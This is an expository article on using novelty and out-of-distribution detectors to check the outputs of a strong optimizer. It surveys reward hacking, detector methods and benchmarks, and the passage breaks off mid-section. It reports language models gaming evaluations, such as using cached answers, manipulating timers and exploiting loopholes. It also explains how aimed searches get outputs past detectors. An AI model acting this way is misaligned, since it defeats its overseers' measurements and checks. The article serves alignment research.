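# Open-set recognition and novelty detection as checks on the outputs of a strong optimizer

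## What it means to check an optimizer's output against human examples

Open-set recognition and novelty detection are branches of machine learning that deal with items unlike anything in a model's training data. A food classifier should decline to name a dish when a user uploads a selfie, and a self-driving car should hand control to a person when it encounters an object that its training didn't cover. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives both examples. In these cases the strange item comes from outside the system, but the same methods might also be used to check what a machine has produced. A system that searches hard for the best design, answer or plan often returns something that no person would have made. Its strangeness might be a sign that the search has gone wrong, or it might be the reason for running the search.

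### Optimizers, proxies and reward hacking

An optimizer, or search, examines many candidates and returns the one with the highest score. If X is the set of candidates and f is the score, the optimizer returns x* = arg max f(x) over X.

Best-of-N sampling is about the simplest case. A language model writes N answers to the same prompt. A reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, then scores them, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this as a Monte Carlo search, which uses random draws to look for a high score. According to the review, a larger N also makes it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

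That warning applies well beyond language models, because f is usually a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what people want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) writes r* for the designer's real preferences between outcomes and r̂ for the proxy that the system maximizes. Reward hacking means getting a high proxy score in a way that fails the purpose behind it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gives a minimal example, in which the proxy reward is 1 if a test file reports success and the true reward is 1 if the model has solved the puzzle. A hack is any attempt with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

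*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) collects cases from language models. In some of them, the evaluator METR found models using cached answers or manipulating the timer that measured them. The review also cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a variant tuned by reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one family of models, and the review draws no general trend from it. Marklund and colleagues add that most documented reward hacks have been benign and that designers can typically fix the objective afterwards. They worry about systems capable enough that the first failure is serious.

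### Why the best-scoring candidate tends to be extreme

Stuart Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) gave what has become the standard explanation of how an optimizer's output can go wrong. When an outcome depends on n variables and the score on only k of them, the optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people who care about one of those variables may strongly dislike the result. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) quotes this passage and gives the example of a system that learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 examples and 10,000 counterexamples, and then has to make some. It may produce extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper and easier to make and still fit the description it has learned.

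*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned the remark into a theorem. In its model, the world has L attributes, people value all of them, and limited resources mean that more of one leaves less for the others. The proxy includes only some of the attributes. The theorem states that if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

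Their example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four values can total at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each and a utility of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, and no value can fall below zero, the optimizer ends at about 7.1 for each of those two and zero for the others. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

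The theorem assumes that attributes compete for resources, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the end state it describes is not necessarily bad. An Alignment Forum essay, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, questions Russell's claim on different grounds. The claim is likely true when the objective pushes some variable to a value that would not occur naturally, but it is less obvious when the objective only requires plausible values. So the tendency toward extremes seems to arise mainly under hard maximization.

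Errors in the proxy often lead the optimizer away from the data the proxy was fit to. Suppose biologists have measured how strongly a limited set of DNA sequences binds to a protein, and fit a model to predict the rest. The model is least reliable far from the measured sequences, and any sequence it badly overrates there rises to the top of the ranking. *Training Diffusion Language Models for Black-Box Optimization* (2026) describes this drift as a common problem in searches that rely on such a model.

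But a hack need not be unusual. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a model small enough to calculate exactly. One proxy in it overrates rare, poor outputs. As optimization pressure increases, true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. Another proxy makes its largest error on an output that was already common before optimization. With this proxy, one optimization method reaches a proxy reward of 0.87 and a true reward of 0.04 by returning an ordinary output, which a check for unfamiliar items would not flag.

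Strange outputs can also be good. *Researchers used deep learning and an evolutionary algorithm to design chips* describes how a group at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras searched for wireless components by generating variations and testing their fitness. The group built a handful of the designs, and they worked. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," the lead researcher, Kaushik Sengupta, says in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. Marklund and colleagues would trace both the good surprises and the bad ones to objectives that score only outcomes, which let a system find methods that people do not know, some of them extreme.

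### Support

The support of a body of human-made examples is the region of possible items in which such examples can occur, and an item outside that region is off-support. The region is larger than the set of examples. A sensible new screwdriver matches none of the 10,000 earlier ones exactly, but it still falls within the support. Taylor and colleagues point out that a system that accepted only exact matches might conclude that it could not make a screwdriver at all. Nobody knows the true support of "screwdriver", so any check has to estimate it from a finite sample.

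Staying within the support of the human distribution is also a weaker condition than matching the distribution, which includes how often each kind of item occurs. If a search always returned the same answer, one that people give only rarely, every output would be within the support, but the outputs together would not match the human distribution. Checking items one at a time would miss this.

Another difficulty is deciding which differences count. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) separates covariate shift, where the features change but the right label stays the same (a dog in a raincoat against a dark background), from semantic shift, where a new kind of thing appears (a fox, for a classifier trained only on dogs and cats). According to Yang and colleagues, most detection research aims to detect semantic shift and expects a good model to handle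 covariate shift. This focus is poorly suited to checking an optimizer's output, because the change that matters may be one that detection research usually ignores. A tiny screwdriver, for example, is arguably still a screwdriver. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions, such as medical imaging, where a model should reject any departure from its training data.

### Four detection tasks

One-class classification learns a boundary around a class from examples of that class alone. Engineers use it to monitor machinery such as gearboxes, where they have plenty of data on normal running and very little on failure.

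Novelty detection flags new items that differ from a body of normal data, which may form one class or several. Yang and colleagues note that people who work on it tend to treat a flagged item as something to learn from, not as an error or a fraud.

Open-set recognition sorts items into known classes and rejects items that belong to none of them. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats novelty detection and one-class classification as the extreme case with only one known class.

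Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs that come from a different source than a model's training data. For classifiers, it is nearly the same task as open-set recognition, except that researchers usually test OOD detection with separate datasets and open-set recognition with classes held out from a single dataset.

*Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) criticizes the loose use of these terms, but the differences between them matter little for checking an optimizer. "Detector" will therefore cover all four, meaning any method that scores how unlike the examples an item is and flags it if the score passes a threshold. How to respond to a flag is a separate choice. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) lists asking a person, moving to a safe state and declining to answer as possible responses. A detector also does not look for mistakes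 on familiar material, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) assigns to a different field, misclassification detection.

### Scores, thresholds and two measures of success

Take ten screwdrivers. People made six of them, and four are off-support. A detector gives each a strangeness score, and the table lists them in order. (Many papers run the scale the other way, with high scores for normal items. The arithmetic is the same.)

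| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | human | human | human | human | human | off-support | off-support | human | off-support | off-support |

The detector accepts an item if its score is at or below a threshold. With a threshold of 5, it rejects one of the six human-made screwdrivers and accepts one of the four off-support items. A threshold high enough to accept all six screwdrivers would also accept more of the off-support items.

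AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector ranks items, without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random off-support item scores as stranger than a random normal one, with ties counting half. Six normal and four off-support items make 24 pairs. The off-support items at 8 and 9 each outscore all six normal ones, the item at 6 outscores five, and the item at 5 outscores four and ties with one. The AUROC is therefore (6 + 6 + 5 + 4.5) / 24, or about 0.90. A perfect detector would reach 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to score off-support items as more normal than the normal ones.

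FPR95 is the share of off-support items that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal items. ("FPR" stands for false positive rate, since the literature counts normal items as the positives.) Accepting five of the six normal items gives only 83%, so the threshold has to rise to 7 to include all six. The detector then also accepts the off-support items at 5 and 6, which are half of the off-support items, so its FPR95 is 50% even though it scores a respectable 0.90 on the other measure.

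Both figures also depend on correct labels in the test data. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of several popular test sets that were supposed to contain none of the 1,000 object classes in ImageNet, a standard image collection. In one set, Places, 59.5% of the inspected images contained an object from those classes.

### Blind, penalized and aimed search

AUROC and FPR95 measure average performance over a fixed collection of off-support items. An optimizer's output differs from the average item, and the size of the difference depends on whether and how the search uses the detector.

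A search is blind when its objective doesn't include the detector, as in best-of-N sampling against a reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which performance first rises with N and then falls as the search finds answers that the reward model scores too highly. A detector that checks the winning answer afterwards may still miss a problem, but the search has not favored answers that get past it. This no longer holds if an operator reruns the search until the detector accepts a result, because the detector is then part of the selection.

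A penalized search maximizes f(x) − w·d(x), where f is the objective, d is the detector's strangeness score, and w is the weight of the penalty, so the detector guides the search at every step. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) belongs to this family. It builds closeness to the known designs into the model that predicts a design's value, because optimizers otherwise drift to regions with little data, where the model's estimates are too high.

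Researchers test a detector's robustness by running an aimed search, which looks for off-support items that the detector accepts. For instance, *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) compares detectors on images that the experimenters altered, over a range of strengths, to change each detector's own score.

A detector's performance against one kind of search is a poor guide to its performance against another. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested a detector that measures how stable a classifier's decision is when the image is slightly disturbed. Against images altered to fool only the classifier, its AUROC was 0.83, 0.80 and 0.73 at three increasing strengths. When the alterations targeted the detector too, AUROC fell to 0.09 at the middle strength and 0.05 at the highest, far worse than guessing,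 though these images also fooled the classifier less often.

There are four main views on how to handle an optimizer's strange outputs, and all of them appear at least in outline in the agenda by Taylor and colleagues. The first is to flag outputs that are unlike the human examples, using a deliberately cautious boundary that Taylor and colleagues call a conservative concept. Skeptics of this plan hold that the search will find outputs the detector wrongly accepts, so the check fails just when the optimizer is strong. A third view is to keep the search close to what people already do, so that the result needs less inspection. The fourth is to consult a person whenever the examples are consistent with more than one answer about a new output.

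## How detectors draw a boundary around examples

To flag outputs that are unlike the human examples, a detector has to turn a finite set of examples into an accepted region. Most detectors describe each item with a list of numbers (its features), use a formula to turn those numbers into a strangeness score, and compare the score with a threshold. Engineers commonly set the threshold by scoring normal items held back from training and picking the value that accepts 95% or 99% of them. The methods differ mainly in the formula, and every formula relies on an assumption about where the unseen items lie.

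The features of a screwdriver might be the lengths of its handle and blade. For images, researchers usually use the activations of a trained neural network as features. These are the numbers its internal units produce when it processes the image. Many detectors use the activations from the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores.

### Planes and spheres

Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, described the one-class support vector machine, which finds a simple region that contains most of the examples. The method does not estimate how common each kind of item is, which is a harder problem.

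The method maps every item x to a point φ(x) in a new space, usually one with very many dimensions. It then looks for a plane that separates the examples from the origin and lies as far from the origin as possible. For n examples, the problem is to

minimize ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to ⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

Here w sets the direction of the plane and ρ sets its offset. The detector accepts a new item x if ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ ≥ ρ. The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which example i falls short of the plane, and it is zero for examples that meet this condition.

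The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, is the maximum share of training examples that can fall outside the boundary and be rejected. Suppose ρ is lowered by a tiny amount δ at the solution. The objective rises by δ through the term −ρ and falls by δ/(νn) for each example outside the boundary. If more than νn examples were outside, the change would improve the objective, so the plane would not have been optimal. With 1,000 examples and ν = 0.05, at most 50 fall outside. Raising ρ instead shows that at least νn examples lie on the boundary or outside it. ν does not limit the share of off-support items that the detector accepts.

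The mapping φ can make a flat plane in the new space correspond to a closed, often irregular boundary around the examples in the original one. The usual choice of φ is the one that belongs to the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which measures how similar two items are. With this kernel the detector never has to compute φ. Its score becomes Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x), a weighted sum of the new item's similarity to each example, with weights that add up to 1. The similarity is 0.61 at a distance of σ from an example and 0.01 at 3σ, so an item far from every example scores close to zero and lands outside the boundary.

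The operator still has to choose σ. If it is too small, the detector draws a separate, tight boundary around each example and rejects sensible new items. If it is too large, the boundary expands to include much that is unlike the examples. Without off-support items to test on, the operator can learn little from the data about which error is worse.

Support vector data description uses a sphere in place of the plane. It looks for the center c and radius R of the smallest sphere that encloses the examples, again with some slack:

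minimize R² + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

The slack matters because one bad example can greatly enlarge a boundary that must contain every example. The smallest circle around the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1) has radius 1. Adding a mislabeled point at (8, 0) increases the radius to 4 and makes the accepted area 16 times as large. With a Gaussian kernel, the sphere and the plane give the same detector because every φ(x) has length 1, so the points closest to c are also those with the largest inner product with c.

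The detector uses the smallest sphere because a smaller region should admit fewer outliers. This follows if outliers are spread fairly evenly over the space, which is a natural guess when no one has seen any.

Deep support vector data description learns the mapping as well. A neural network with weights W takes the place of φ, and training pulls the examples toward a fixed center:

minimize (1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2)‖W‖².

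The last term keeps the weights small. The strangeness score of a new item is its squared distance from c. This objective has a degenerate solution in which the network maps every input to c, so all the examples have a distance of zero and the detector accepts everything. Designers block the obvious ways of reaching this solution, for instance by removing the constant (bias) terms from the network and choosing a center that an all-zero network would not produce. Even so, nothing in the objective pushes unseen items away from c. The method relies on those items staying far from c as the network learns to map the examples close to it.

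### Distance from the examples

Nearest-neighbor detection skips the fitting step. It stores the feature vector h(xᵢ) of every training item and scores a new item by its distance to the k-th closest one:

dₖ(x) = ‖h(x) − h(x₍ₖ₎)‖.

With k = 1, a single odd training example would make everything near it look normal, and a larger k guards against this. The method assumes little about the shape of the normal region, only that unseen items lie farther from the examples than the examples lie from one another. Its drawback is storage. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* that the stored set never reduces to a fixed-size summary, so an operator has to maintain an index of examples and update it as the data change.

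Mahalanobis distance is at the other extreme. It replaces the stored examples with their mean μ and their covariance matrix C, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together:

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ).

Suppose the two features of a screwdriver are handle length and blade length, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, because long handles usually come with long blades. For a screwdriver with handle a and blade b, the formula becomes

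D² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19.

A screwdriver at (2, 2) has a long handle and a long blade, and its squared distance is 0.8/0.19, or about 4.2. One at (2, −2) has a long handle and a stubby blade, and its squared distance is 15.2/0.19 = 80. If the features follow a normal distribution, 99% of ordinary screwdrivers have a squared distance below 9.2, so the detector accepts the first and rejects the second. Both are about 2.8 from the average in a straight line, and their individual measurements are equally unusual, so the second is rejected only for its combination of features.

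The method assumes that the examples form one roughly elliptical cloud. If half the screwdrivers had a handle length near −5 and the other half near 5, the average would be 0, and the detector would rate a handle length of 0 as perfectly normal even though no example comes close to it. Nearest-neighbor distance would flag it. For classifiers, the standard version therefore computes a separate mean for each class, shares one covariance matrix among them, and uses the distance to the closest class mean. A later variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, also fits one cloud to all the training data and subtracts the distance to that cloud, which is meant to cancel variation unrelated to the classes.

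Yahiaoui and colleagues use a shape between these extremes. Their detector groups the training images of each class into clusters and draws a box around each cluster, using the lowest and highest value of every feature it monitors. In the simpler version of the score, the detector counts how many of a new image's features fall outside each box of the predicted class and takes the lowest count. A single box would accept the stubby screwdriver at (2, −2) if some examples reached 2 on one feature and others reached −2 on the other. Many small boxes follow the diagonal cloud more closely. The number of clusters is the square root of the number of training images in the class, so a class of 5,000 images gets 70 boxes.

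Whatever the boundary's shape, the detector's performance depends heavily on which features the boundary encloses. Using CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, Yahiaoui and colleagues varied how many network layers their detector monitored. Adding three convolutional layers to the penultimate one raised AUROC from 0.83 to 0.90 on outliers from very different datasets, but lowered it from 0.80 to 0.77 on outliers that resembled the training images. Their explanation is that the earlier layers register small-scale visual patterns, which the similar outliers share with normal images, so the extra features add noise.

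Tamang and colleagues note that semantic shift can occur while P(X), the distribution of the features, stays the same and only the right label for those features changes. A detector that uses only X cannot detect this shift, whatever its formula. For example, if an optimizer saves money by making a screwdriver from a brittle alloy and the features record only lengths, the screwdriver looks normal.

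### A classifier's own confidence

When a system already includes a classifier, the cheapest detector uses the classifier's output. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, zⱼ for each of its K classes, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ).

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) flags an item as unfamiliar if the classifier's highest class probability is low. Logits of 6, 2 and 1 give a highest probability of 0.98, so the detector would accept the item. The method relies on the classifier being undecided between the known classes when an item is unfamiliar.

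MSP partly measures whether the classifier is about to make a mistake, not just whether an input is an outlier. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared detectors on 56 versions of one image classifier. MSP separated outliers from correctly classified normal images with an AUROC of 0.91, but from misclassified normal images with an AUROC of only 0.68. Nearest-neighbor distance fell much less, from 0.89 to 0.84, and GRAM, which compares correlations between activations in many layers, scored 0.90 on both. A person who uses MSP to check outputs will therefore spend part of the time looking at ordinary items that are merely hard to classify.

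The energy score uses the overall size of the logits, which softmax throws away:

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Logits of 1, −3 and −4 are each 5 lower than logits of 6, 2 and 1. The two sets give exactly the same probabilities, but their energies are about −1.0 and −6.0. Higher energy counts as stranger, so the item with the lower logits is scored as less familiar. A simpler detector, the maximum logit score, uses only the largest zⱼ. Both detectors rely on the assumption that an unfamiliar item produces weak evidence for every known class.

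Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a classifier has one feature x, two classes with logits x and −x, and training examples that all lie between −2 and 2. At x = 1 the top probability is 0.88. At x = 50 it is so close to 1 that a computer may round it to 1, and the energy is −50, compared with about −2 at the edge of the training data. MSP and the energy score would both rate the most extreme item as the most normal. Real networks are more complicated, but an item still only has to raise the logits to look familiar.

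### Open space risk

The classifier in that example divided the whole line between its two classes, including the parts where it had no data. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave a way to measure this fault. The paper illustrates it with a classifier that learns to tell dogs from frogs and birds. The classifier puts a boundary between the known classes and labels everything on one side "dog", including a raccoon, because no training example led it to separate raccoons from dogs.

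Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier assigns an item to the class of interest and 0 elsewhere. Let O be the part of the accepted region that lies far from any training example, and let S be a large ball that contains both O and the positive examples. Open space risk is the share of the accepted region that lies in open space:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx.

Suppose the examples fill a disc of radius 1, everything outside that disc is open space, and S is a disc of radius 10. A classifier that accepts half of S, including all the examples, has an open space risk of (50π − π)/50π, or 98%. One that accepts only a disc of radius 1.1 around the examples has a risk of 17%. The same margin gives a much higher risk when there are more features. With 100 features, a ball of radius 1.1 has nearly 14,000 times the volume of a ball of radius 1, so the risk is above 99.99%.

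A classifier could bring the risk to zero by accepting nothing outside a tiny neighborhood of the examples, and it would then reject most new dogs. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open set recognition as finding the function f that minimizes R_O(f) + λR_E(f), where R_E measures errors on the training data and λ sets how much those errors count. They also define the openness of a problem, which compares the number of classes in training with the number that turn up in use:

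openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes)).

If a system trains on 10 classes, has to identify those 10, and encounters only those 10, openness is 0. If it encounters 90 classes in total, openness is 55%. They say that for almost any unrestricted use, the number of classes grows so quickly that openness approaches 100%.

Measuring risk by volume relies on the principle of indifference. Where there is no reason to prefer one label to another, Scheirer and colleagues treat all labels as equally likely, which makes equal volumes of open space equally risky. They present this as one possible definition and mention that others could be more precise. It seems a fair default for items that turn up by accident. But an optimizer picks its outputs for their score, so a small pocket of accepted open space could matter far out of proportion to its volume.

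Their remedy, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane parallel to the first, so the classifier accepts a slab of space instead of a half-space. The slab would exclude the raccoon if the raccoon lay beyond the second plane, but it still extends without limit in every direction parallel to the planes.

### OpenMax

The definition of open space risk leaves open how to measure "far", and in which space. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, measure it in the layer of a deep network that feeds the softmax function. They call an image's full set of scores in that layer its activation vector, v. Their method, OpenMax, works without retraining the network:

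1. For each class j, take the training images that the network classifies correctly and average their activation vectors. The result, μⱼ, is a typical pattern for the class.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from μⱼ, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, motivates this choice. The fitted curve, Fⱼ(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τⱼ)/λⱼ)^κⱼ), estimates the probability that an image at distance d from μⱼ is an outlier for the class.
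3. For a new image, take the few classes with the highest scores and reduce each score according to the image's distance dⱼ from the class pattern: v̂ⱼ = vⱼ(1 − aⱼFⱼ(dⱼ)). The factor aⱼ is largest for the top class and falls with rank.
4. Give everything removed in this way to a new class, "unknown", whose score is v̂₀ = Σⱼ vⱼaⱼFⱼ(dⱼ).
5. Apply softmax to the enlarged list of scores. Reject the image if "unknown" comes out on top, or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

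This example reuses the scores 6, 2 and 1 and revises only the top class, with a factor of 1. If the image lies well within the usual range and F is 0.1, the top score drops to 5.4, "unknown" gets 0.6, and the top class still wins with a probability of 0.95. If the image lies far out and F is 0.9, the top score drops to 0.6, "unknown" gets 5.4, and "unknown" wins with a probability of 0.95. MSP would have given the top class a probability of 0.98 in both cases.

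The method uses the whole vector of scores because related classes respond together. An image of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores for great white sharks and whales, but not those for birds or baseballs. An image that scores high on "hammerhead" without the rest of that pattern is suspect. Bendale and Boult intended the method to catch images constructed to fool a classifier as well as unknown objects. OpenMax therefore relies on unseen items breaking the usual pattern of scores. An unknown species of shark might still fit the pattern, so the last step also applies an ordinary confidence threshold.

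Bendale and Boult proved that OpenMax has bounded open space risk. The guarantee applies to the space of activation vectors, so OpenMax can still accept an image unlike anything in the training set if the network gives it a typical vector. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) write in *COSTARR* that neither OpenMax nor a related method, the Extreme Value Machine, performed much better in experiments than a good ordinary classifier.

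### Missing familiar features and present strange ones

One explanation for such results is the familiarity hypothesis, that detectors built on deep networks respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. This matters for an optimizer's output because a design might have every feature that made earlier designs good, along with one that nobody has tried before. A detector that responds only to missing features would not flag it.

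Rabinowitz and colleagues trace the problem to how the final layer computes logits. The logit for a class is a weighted sum of features, zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢhᵢ (plus a constant), and training drives many of the weights close to zero, since a feature that identifies birds doesn't help identify trucks. If an unknown image strongly activates a feature with a near-zero weight, the logit barely changes. For one ImageNet class, normal images had an average logit of 8.96, and unknown images that the network assigned to the class averaged 8.14, so the logit alone barely distinguishes them.

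COSTARR, the detector from Rabinowitz and colleagues, joins the raw features hᵢ and the weighted products wⱼᵢhᵢ into one vector and measures the angle between this vector and its average for the predicted class. It then multiplies that similarity by the top logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. On the same images, the scores averaged 0.65 for normal images and 0.37 for unknown ones. Rabinowitz and colleagues report statistically significant improvements across five network architectures. COSTARR still works only if what is strange about an input shows up somewhere in the network's features, but the strangeness no longer has to lower the logit.

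Another recent method, PostMax, divides the top logit by the length of the feature vector, because its developers observed that unknown images produce longer vectors than known ones. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite other work that found shorter vectors for unknown images, and conclude that there is no consistent pattern. Where unknown images have shorter vectors, the division makes them look more like known images.

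### Training on sample outliers

All of the methods so far learn from normal data alone. If a developer can collect some outliers in advance, the classifier can train on them. Outlier exposure adds a term to the training loss that rewards the network for spreading its probability evenly over the K known classes whenever it processes a sample outlier x′:

loss = −log p_y(x) − λ(1/K) Σⱼ log pⱼ(x′),

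where y is the correct class of the normal item x and λ sets the weight of the outliers. A detector such as MSP can then pick out the items on which the network is undecided. The objectosphere loss goes further and also trains the network to give sample outliers short feature vectors and normal items long ones. A plainer approach adds one more output to the classifier, a class K + 1 that stands for "none of these".

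Each of these methods assumes that later outliers will resemble the samples, or at least that what the network learns from the samples will carry over to them. In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption at two scales. They trained classifiers in five ways, including the three just described, and combined each with five scoring methods, among them MSP, the maximum logit and OpenMax. The small tests used four known classes of small images. The large tests used three versions of ImageNet, with sample outliers that were progressively harder to tell from the known classes.

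Outlier exposure and the objectosphere loss did well in the small tests, but in the large ones they could do worse than a classifier trained without outliers. A network that learns to shorten the feature vectors of sample outliers also shortens those of any known class that looks like them. Van den Bergh and colleagues call this magnitude collapse. No scoring method applied afterwards can restore the lost information. The K + 1 class avoided the problem and beat the other training methods at both scales.

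This matters when detectors are used to check a search. Sample outliers that look nothing like the normal items are easy to collect, but the network learns little about hard cases from them. Outliers close to the boundary would be more informative, but those are the ones that made the more elaborate training methods perform worse.

### How the methods compare on ordinary benchmarks

OpenOOD is a standard benchmark that runs detectors on the same pretrained classifiers and divides the outliers into far and near groups. For ImageNet, the far outliers are wildlife photographs, textures and a broad set of other images. The near outliers come from SSB-hard and NINCO, two datasets whose classes are closer in meaning to the known ones. Nobody selected these images for a high score of any kind, so the results show how detectors perform without optimization pressure.

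Yahiaoui and colleagues give results for a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. In the table, higher AUROC and lower FPR95 are better.

| Detector | AUROC, far | FPR95, far | AUROC, near | FPR95, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.85 | 51% | 0.76 | 66% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.74 | 63% | 0.55 | 85% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.86 | 41% | 0.77 | 65% |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.90 | 34% | 0.71 | 71% |
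| Bounding boxes | 0.95 | 22% | 0.79 | 66% |
| SCALE | 0.97 | 17% | 0.81 | 60% |

SCALE rescales the network's internal activations and then computes an energy score. The bounding-box row is for a version that counts exceeded limits and averages over the likely classes instead of using only the top one.

Every detector in the table does much worse on near outliers than on far ones. SCALE accepts 17% of far outliers and 60% of near ones. MSP, a 2017 method that needs no extra computation, accepts about three times as many far outliers as SCALE but only slightly more near ones (66%). Mahalanobis distance is barely better than guessing on near outliers. If an optimizer returned something wildly unlike the examples, it would probably be a far outlier, whereas a screwdriver slightly too thin to be safe would be more like a near one.

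The ranking in the table holds for one classifier and one dataset. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small images, SCALE's AUROC on far outliers was 0.86, below MSP at 0.91 and nearest neighbors at 0.93. The type of network matters just as much. With a ViT-B/16, a transformer, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose to 0.93 on far outliers and 0.79 on near ones. ASH, a relative of SCALE that prunes activations, was a leading detector with the ResNet-50, where its AUROC on far outliers was 0.96, but with the transformer it scored 0.52, about the same as random guessing.

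These comparisons vary the data or the design of the network, which makes it hard to say what caused the difference. Krumpl and colleagues held both fixed by comparing 56 ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet that differed only in training procedure. Some were trained on blended or distorted images, some on images altered to cause errors, and some with newer recipes that raise accuracy. They ran 21 detectors on each classifier, using eight outlier datasets in four categories: near, far, extreme (such as handwritten digits) and synthetic.

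The category of outlier explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The combination of classifier and detector explained another 21%, far more than either alone. Without the near outliers, which all the detectors identify poorly, the combination's share rose to 33%. So it makes limited sense to ask which detector is best without saying how the classifier was built.

More accurate classifiers weren't reliably better for detection either. AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50 (a rank correlation of 0.38). Above that, the average correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). SCALE and ReAct, which clips unusually high activations, declined noticeably, while GRAM hardly changed. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that some of the newer training recipes compress the features into a smaller range, so that outliers and normal images overlap more. Detectors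 tuned to a conventionally trained network can then no longer rely on the activation patterns they were tuned to.

SCALE still had the best average rank over the 56 classifiers, 5.2 out of 21, so good benchmark results do have some value. But its results varied widely, and many of the highest-ranked detectors could be mediocre with some classifiers. For networks trained in unusual ways, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or on statistics of many activations, such as nearest neighbors, relative Mahalanobis distance and GRAM. Otherwise they advise testing several detectors on the network itself. Such a test needs outliers like those the detector will have to detect, and an optimizer's operator may have no good way to collect them before it has run.

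## The case for flagging whatever is unlike the human examples

Nobody can collect examples of a failure that no one has thought of, but examples of what people want are much easier to get. If a system learns from these a narrow enough definition of a good screwdriver, it can reject a bad one even if it has never encountered that kind of failure, so its designers don't have to foresee what the search will return.

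### The number example

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an article from an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, introduces the idea with a guessing game. Someone has in mind a category of numbers that includes 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 or 28. At least four rules fit these examples.

| Rule | Numbers accepted | Chance of drawing these four examples |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | no limit | 0 |
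| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 1 in 6,561 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 1 in 2,401 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 1 in 256 |

"All odd numbers" is the simplest rule, but it accepts −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which resemble the examples only in being odd. The rule that accepts only the four examples is useless for making anything new. Arbital defines a conservative concept as a simple boundary that accepts as few things as possible. Both middle rules fit this definition, though the prime rule is slightly more complicated and conservative than the other.

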